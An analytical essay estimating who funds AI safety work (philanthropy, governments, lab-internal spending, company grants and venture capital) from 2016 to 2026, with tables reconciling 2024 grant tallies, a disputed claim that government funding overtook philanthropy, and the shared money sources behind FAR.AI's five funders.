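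Grants from a foundation whose assets are shares in a frontier lab could be counted as either philanthropy or company spending. One can argue that they are philanthropy because a gift of shares separates the money from the company. Good Ventures, for example, has been giving away a Facebook fortune for more than a decade, and it would be odd to count its malaria grants as spending by Meta. But the amount a foundation can give depends on the company's success, and in some arrangements the company or its directors still decide who gets the money.

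Funding is better classified by who controls the grants than by where the wealth came from. It counts as company funding if the company can decide where the money goes, and as philanthropy if independent people decide, whatever stock it came from.

| Money | Who decides on grants | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' and Tallinn's Anthropic shares | the donors and their advisers | philanthropy |
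| Anthropic founders' and employees' own gifts | the individuals | philanthropy |
| Anthropic's match of employees' gifts | see below | company |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | a subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns | company |
| OpenAI Foundation | a board that overlaps with the company's | philanthropy, on its own line |

The match is hard to classify because the employee probably mostly decides who receives it, but the shares are the company's. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic recorded a large accounting expense for its giving, so the shareholders bear the cost. The match therefore counts here as company funding. If an employee gives a safety nonprofit $100 in shares under a three-for-one match, that adds $100 to philanthropy and $300 to company funding. On the estimates above, the match is about 70% of the combined $76 billion.

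The founders' gifts raise a smaller doubt, because the people choosing the grants would still help run the company. Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast the 50.1% of votes attached to a special share. As individuals, though, they could fund the company's critics if they liked.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation legally controls the OpenAI company, and its directors have a duty to its charitable mission. But according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year since the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding an independent director. The review concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their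 intent.

A foundation with such a board might hesitate to fund an evaluator whose report could lower the value of the company's shares. No grant list yet exists to show whether this one does. Until one exists, it seems best to count the Foundation's money as philanthropy, since it can't legally return to the company's investors, and to show it on a separate line so that readers can reclassify it. This choice affects perhaps $32 million for 2026. If the Foundation ever spent 1% of its stake a year on model safety, the choice would affect $1.3 billion a year.

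### Does outside scrutiny now depend on share prices?

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. Berger told Smith that Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Berger also argued that governments move more slowly, that their safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that nobody should want companies to regulate themselves.

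TNW concludes from the same case that if the next wave of donations comes from shares in the labs, a fall in AI valuations would cut funding for checking AI companies just when there might be more reason to check them. Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell.

Safety groups' dependence on AI wealth is still mostly to come. Most of what Coefficient has given since 2014 came from Facebook shares, so Redwood's grant would probably have survived a fall in Anthropic's valuation. The risk grows as groups hire in expectation of AI money that hasn't arrived.

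Bass makes a different accusation, that evaluators such as METR can't judge Anthropic fairly because the organisations that fund METR would lose heavily if Anthropic failed. The incentive is real but indirect, and it would have to work through several people who make no money from the shares. METR also disclosed Anthropic's redactions in its October 2026 assessment, which is some evidence against the charge, because a group protecting Anthropic's share price would have had an easy reason not to mention them.

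The usual reply to worries about dependence is that the field now has more donors. According to Pollard, Berger told an audience in July that there was plenty of room for other organisations and that Coefficient would not be overwhelmingly dominant. Asked about Anthropic's influence, he told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder and expected midsize donors to matter a great deal.

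Having more donors protects a safety group when one of them loses interest, but not when they all hold the same shares and the price falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group replaces one donor giving $10 million a year with ten giving $1 million each. If one of the ten loses interest, the group loses $1 million instead of everything, so it can also publish a finding that annoys one of them. But if all ten hold Anthropic shares and halve their giving when the price halves, the group loses $5 million, as it would have with a single donor who did the same. If only five hold the shares, it loses $2.5 million.

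Having many donors protects a group if one of them changes their mind, but a crash could still hurt them all at once if they hold similar assets. The $200 million that Coefficient directed from other donors in 2025 reduces the risk of relying on one donor. Whether it also reduces the risk from a crash depends on how many of those donors work in AI. Donors can reduce that risk by selling their shares and holding the proceeds in other assets, but most of Anthropic's staff can't do that until spring 2027.

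## The shares compared, 2015 to 2026

Donors publish most of their grants, governments publish budgets, and frontier labs publish almost nothing, so the figures in a table of all the payers vary widely in quality. Below, "recorded" amounts come mostly from published grants, "estimated" amounts depend on at least one guess, and "unknown" means that nobody has published enough to support a guess.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 |
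|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $4.1m, estimated | $21m to $40m, estimated | $75m to $110m, recorded | $0.5bn to $1.6bn, estimated |
| Government | unknown, partly in the next row | unknown | $80m to $130m, estimated | $90m to $190m, estimated |
| Universities and academic funders | $0.9m, estimated | unknown | about $1m, estimated | unknown |
| Company grants to outsiders | unknown | unknown | $7m to $14m, recorded | $10m to $25m, estimated |
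| Labs' own safety work | $0.8m to $3.2m, estimated | unknown, perhaps $6m | $32m to $390m, estimated | $0.9bn to $3bn, estimated |
| Philanthropy's share | 50% to 71% | unknown | 12% to 48% | 13% to 62% |
| Government's share | unknown | unknown | 13% to 53% | 2% to 12% |
| Companies' share | 14% to 39% | unknown | 14% to 72% | 34% to 84% |

The last three rows give the widest range of shares that the amounts allow. For example, philanthropy's lowest share is calculated from its lowest amount and every other source's highest amount. The 2024 and 2026 shares leave out universities' own money.

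The 2016 column comes from Farquhar's estimate, with the cost of a company researcher varied from $150,000 to $600,000 a year.

Only philanthropy has a usable figure for 2019, and it is a range. The upper end is 80,000 Hours' $40 million, and the lower end leaves out the OpenAI grant and half of CSET's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second regular source of money, was still small. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million for the round at the end of that year, some of which went to other causes, such as longevity research. Company spending grew from $1.6 million in 2016 to about $32 million in 2023, and a steady rate of growth would put 2019 at about $6 million, or 13% to 22% of combined donor and company spending. But the 2016 and 2023 figures are themselves guesses, so this estimate is too uncertain to use for the 2019 shares.

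The 2026 column has the widest ranges. The lower figure for philanthropy counts only named awards. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated on 1 November, lists $240.6 million in 2026 grants from Coefficient's AI fund and mentions three large awards missing from the fund's list, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. Adding those awards, but counting only half of a two-year grant to Redwood, brings Coefficient's total to about $446 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.6 million from its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its own estimate. If 86% of that goes to AI, as in 2025, the two funders' total is about $500 million.

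The upper figure starts from the bulletin's forecasts of giving by its 13 funders this year, which total $1.85 billion. The total falls to about $1.6 billion when the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is reduced to the $32 million that might go to model safety, and Lightcone Commons and the training group BlueDot Impact are left out because they mostly pass on other funders' money. That includes $1 billion from Coefficient for all catastrophic risks, not only AI, so the true figure for AI is probably well below the upper figure.

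The labs' figure for 2026 combines Anthropic's safety compute ($0.65 billion to $1.3 billion) with OpenAI's, taken as 1% to 6% of its R&D compute. The upper end also includes about $0.2 billion for staff. The figure omits compute at Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic alone may have outspent every donor, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

Companies' outside grants are small by comparison. They include OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project and a $5 million fund from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Nvidia promised compute "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Because the promise came in October, only about $10 million of it could count toward 2026, even at Nvidia's own valuation.

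### The 2024 case

The best records are for 2024. One tally of that year's grants comes to $111.2 million:

| Funder | Grants in 2024 | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m | philanthropy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m | philanthropy |
| National Science Foundation | $10.0m | government |
| OpenAI's fast grants | $9.9m | company |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0m | philanthropy |
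| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0m | philanthropy |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.0m | company |
| Manifund | $1.5m | philanthropy |
| Others | $1.0m | philanthropy |

Philanthropy supplied $88.3 million of this (79%), companies $12.9 million (12%) and government $10 million (9%).

The labels in the last column slightly oversimplify who paid. Schmidt may have paid half of the fast grants, and Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the science foundation's programme. Moving that money to philanthropy would raise its share to 86% and leave companies and government with about 7% each.

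Some of the amounts are also in doubt. The tally lists $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy, which has itself said about $50 million, and its technical safety grants alone come to about $28 million. The tally's figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers the AI part of its $19.86 million main round but leaves out a $4.1 million round for safeguards built into AI chips. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the fund's own chart shows $41 million for 2024 across all causes, against $24 million for the two rounds it announced. The difference may be grants the fund made on its own initiative, outside the rounds. If AI's share of the larger figure was the same as in the main round, the fund gave about $27 million to AI, twice what the tally shows.

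These sums are hard to predict. A 2023 forecast put 2024 funding at $189 million, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, which actually gave about $5 million. It included only $20 million for the UK taskforce because the forecaster didn't know how many years the taskforce's £100 million would cover.

The tally includes only grants, so it omits that taskforce, which by then had become the UK's AI Safety Institute. If the £100 million lasted two years, the institute had £50 million a year, or about $63 million at $1.25 to the pound. Adding that amount would make the government total seven times as large.

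Lab-internal spending changes the shares even more. The staff method gave $32 million for four companies in 2023, a fair minimum for 2024, excluding most compute. Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute at $5 billion in 2024. Anthropic's total compute bill that year was probably about $1.7 billion, a quarter of its 2025 bill, and about $1 billion of that would be R&D. Safety's share of this combined $6 billion is unknown. It would be $60 million at 1%, and $360 million at the 6% Anthropic measured in July 2026.

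| What the total includes | Total | Philanthropy | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grants only | $111m | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| plus the UK institute | $174m | 51% | 7% | 42% |
| plus labs' safety staff | $206m | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| plus lab compute at 1% | $266m | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| or lab compute at 6% | $567m | 16% | 72% | 13% |

Philanthropy paid for between about a sixth and four-fifths of the field in 2024, depending on what counts as the field. The top row is the relevant one for a nonprofit seeking a grant, since it can't apply for a lab's payroll, but anyone asking who pays for the research needs one of the lower rows. For 2024, the 1% row seems more believable than the 6% row because OpenAI staff told Fortune that the Superalignment team struggled to get compute, though that evidence covers only one team at one company.

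Small changes would also reverse the order of government and philanthropy in the second row. If the table used the £66 million a year that the institute later reported, government would lead by 48% to 46%. Adding the American institute's $20 million would also put government ahead. Moving Schmidt's and Open Philanthropy's money to where it belongs would put philanthropy back in front.

### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

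A history of the field published in July 2026 argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its compiler gathered 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, each with a source, among them 79 grants and programmes worth $763.6 million:

| Payer | Amount | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415.4m | Open Philanthropy $176.8m, Survival and Flourishing Fund $144.0m |
| Government | $339.0m | UK institute $159m, ARIA $74m, Canada $36.5m |
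| Companies | $9.2m | AI Safety Fund |

Philanthropy is the largest source over the whole period, even before any correction. Government leads only when compared with Open Philanthropy alone, or when only the years since 2023 are counted. The company row is almost empty because the dataset leaves out the fast grants and all of the labs' internal spending.

The government total counts funding as announced, so it includes the UK taskforce's £100 million, Canada's five-year budget and ARIA's four-year programme in full, although governments had not yet spent much of the money by June 2026. The philanthropic total includes $176.8 million from Open Philanthropy, which is the sum of the grants the compiler recorded individually. The same dataset also has yearly totals for Open Philanthropy that add up to $304.5 million, and some of its charts are based on the larger figure and others on the smaller.

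Replacing $176.8 million with $304.5 million lowers the government's share of the total from 44% to 38%. Even $304.5 million may be too low, since Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that its running total was more than $450 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million is the exact sum of the rounds it announced from 2020 to 2025. The fund's own chart shows about $216 million to date, including $64 million in 2026, which leaves about $152 million up to the end of 2025. The two sources differ more for single years. For 2023, the announcements total $42.3 million and the chart shows $33 million, probably because the announcements include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose grants Tallinn asked the fund to report with its own.

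Both figures cover all the fund's causes, so neither is a total for AI safety. Estimates of its AI grants come to $53 million up to 2023, $17 million in 2024 (including the chip round) and $29 million in 2025, or about $100 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted that year's grantees by their work in the previous two years. It also reports an impression that earlier rounds spread money over more causes, including nuclear risk. Using the $100 million estimate would lower the philanthropic total by $44 million, while using the figure from the fund's own chart would raise it by $8 million.

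Spreading each government programme's money over the years it covers makes a bigger difference. The taskforce's money had probably all been spent by March 2025, so all of it counts. Five-eighths of ARIA's total, a third of Canada's and an eighth of Australia's fall before July 2026. If about two-thirds of the science foundation's money and a fifth of the Alignment Project's had reached researchers by then, the government total falls from $339 million to about $235 million.

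On its own, that correction understates government funding, because the dataset has no entry for the UK institute's budget after the first £100 million. At £66 million a year, the 15 months to June 2026 add $103 million, which returns the government total almost exactly to its original figure. But the figures for Open Philanthropy also stop at 2024, and its AI fund lists $324.3 million for 2025. That list replaces the earlier range of $110 million to $280 million because it is more complete than the grant counts behind that range.

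| Version, each adding to the one above | Philanthropy | Government | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $415m | $339m | 44% |
| Open Philanthropy at $304.5m | $543m | $339m | 38% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund at $152m | $551m | $339m | 38% |
| Government programmes spread over their years | $551m | $235m | 30% |
| Coefficient's 2025 grants and the UK institute's later budget added | $875m | $338m | 28% |

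(The shares count the $9.2 million from companies in the total.)

Other corrections would raise or lower government's share. The dataset lists €9.08 million for the EU AI Office, but another account puts the figure at about €46.5 million, which would add some $40 million to the government total. That total would fall if it left out the part of the Alignment Project's money that came from companies and charities, and the DARPA money, most of which paid for robustness work outside the narrow sense of AI safety ($10 million in all). Manifund's Trace database, which includes guesses, lists $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003. If that is even roughly right, the dataset misses far more philanthropic money than government money.

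The claim is about a date, though, so the yearly amounts are a better test of it. Announcements do show a crossover in 2023. The taskforce's £100 million and half of the science foundation's programme come to $135 million, against $80 million to $93 million from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Yearly spending looks different:

| | Philanthropy | Government |
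|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $80m to $93m | about $50m |
| 2024 | $75m to $110m | $80m to $130m |
| 2025 | $220m to $350m | about $140m |

The 2023 government figure assumes that the taskforce spent at a rate of £50 million a year for nine months, which is probably too high because it had no chair until June. In 2024 government may have provided slightly more than philanthropy. The 2025 philanthropy figure covers only Coefficient's AI fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its lower end assumes that Coefficient pays each year's grants over two years, much as the government programmes' funding is spread over time. Even at that lower end, government provided far less than philanthropy in 2025.

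Governments became a major payer in 2023 and 2024 after contributing almost nothing before, and the compiler is right that the field no longer has a single source of money. But a lasting crossover appears only if the period compared starts with the taskforce's announcement and ends before Coefficient's recent growth.

### Venture capital

The dataset keeps $268.5 million of venture capital on a separate chart. Five start-ups raised it:

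- Protect AI, $108.5 million
- HiddenLayer, $50 million
- Goodfire, $50 million
- Gray Swan, $40 million
- Lakera, $20 million

If the $268.5 million from investors were added to the $763.6 million of grants, investors would account for 26% of the total, far ahead of companies and not far behind governments.

Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which sell security products to businesses that use AI, raised two-thirds of the total. Their work is closer to ordinary computer security than to AI safety in the narrow sense. Goodfire's interpretability research fits the narrow sense well, and Gray Swan's work testing and protecting AI models fits it in part.

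Leaving out venture capital altogether would also be misleading. Goodfire's $50 million is far more than the roughly $1 million in interpretability grants in the dataset, so a table without it would make it look as if almost nobody outside the labs pays for interpretability. It would be better to enter what Goodfire spends on research each year. If it spent the $50 million over three years and half of it on research (both figures are invented), that would be about $8 million a year, which is several times the recorded grants but still less than 5% of the 2024 total that includes the UK institute.

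Investments can also inflate a total without paying for any work. When Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, the money went to Protect AI's shareholders. Counting that sale as safety funding would add almost as much as all the grants in the dataset combined.

Coefficient has made grants and investments harder to tell apart. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures by default donate their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Such investments could total several hundred million dollars by the end of 2027, according to the malaria charity's page on the arrangement, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* cites. Because the investors give up any return, this money should count as philanthropy when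 the company spends it on safety. The donated shares also fund global health, but counting them there as well would count the same payment twice.

The main table therefore leaves out the $268.5 million, and nobody has yet estimated what any of the five start-ups spends on safety research.

### FAR.AI's five funders

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that studies how AI systems fail under attack, depends on a mix of funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reports more than $30 million in commitments made during 2025 and names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. It plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and support at least 20 fellows a year.

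FAR.AI says a diverse funding base helps it offer long-term posts, stay independent while working with labs and governments, and keep going when funding conditions change. It was publicly thanking its funders, so it was unlikely to complain. But the argument is sensible, since some of FTX's grantees lost funding they were relying on when FTX collapsed.

Some of the five funders share sources of money. Almost all of CSET's known funding came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, so CSET's support may be Coefficient's money passed on. The AI Safety Fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money traces back to Moskovitz, Schmidt, Tallinn, the four companies behind the AI Safety Fund, and two smaller foundations. None of the five funders is a government body.

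FAR.AI doesn't say how much each of the five funders gave or how long the $30 million in commitments will last. Over three years, it would come to $10 million a year, or about $330,000 for each of 30 researchers. Over two years, it would come to $15 million a year, but FAR.AI would need to raise more money sooner. Adding the full $30 million to a table for 2025 would also double-count money already in the funders' totals.

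The overlap grew in 2026. Moskovitz became a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, contributing $29 million alongside Tallinn's $34 million. In that round, FAR.AI received $771,000 from Moskovitz and $7,000 from Tallinn, who also pledged to match up to $97,000 in outside donations. A list of FAR.AI's supporters would still show Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate funders, though most of the money FAR.AI receives from both now comes from Moskovitz's fortune.
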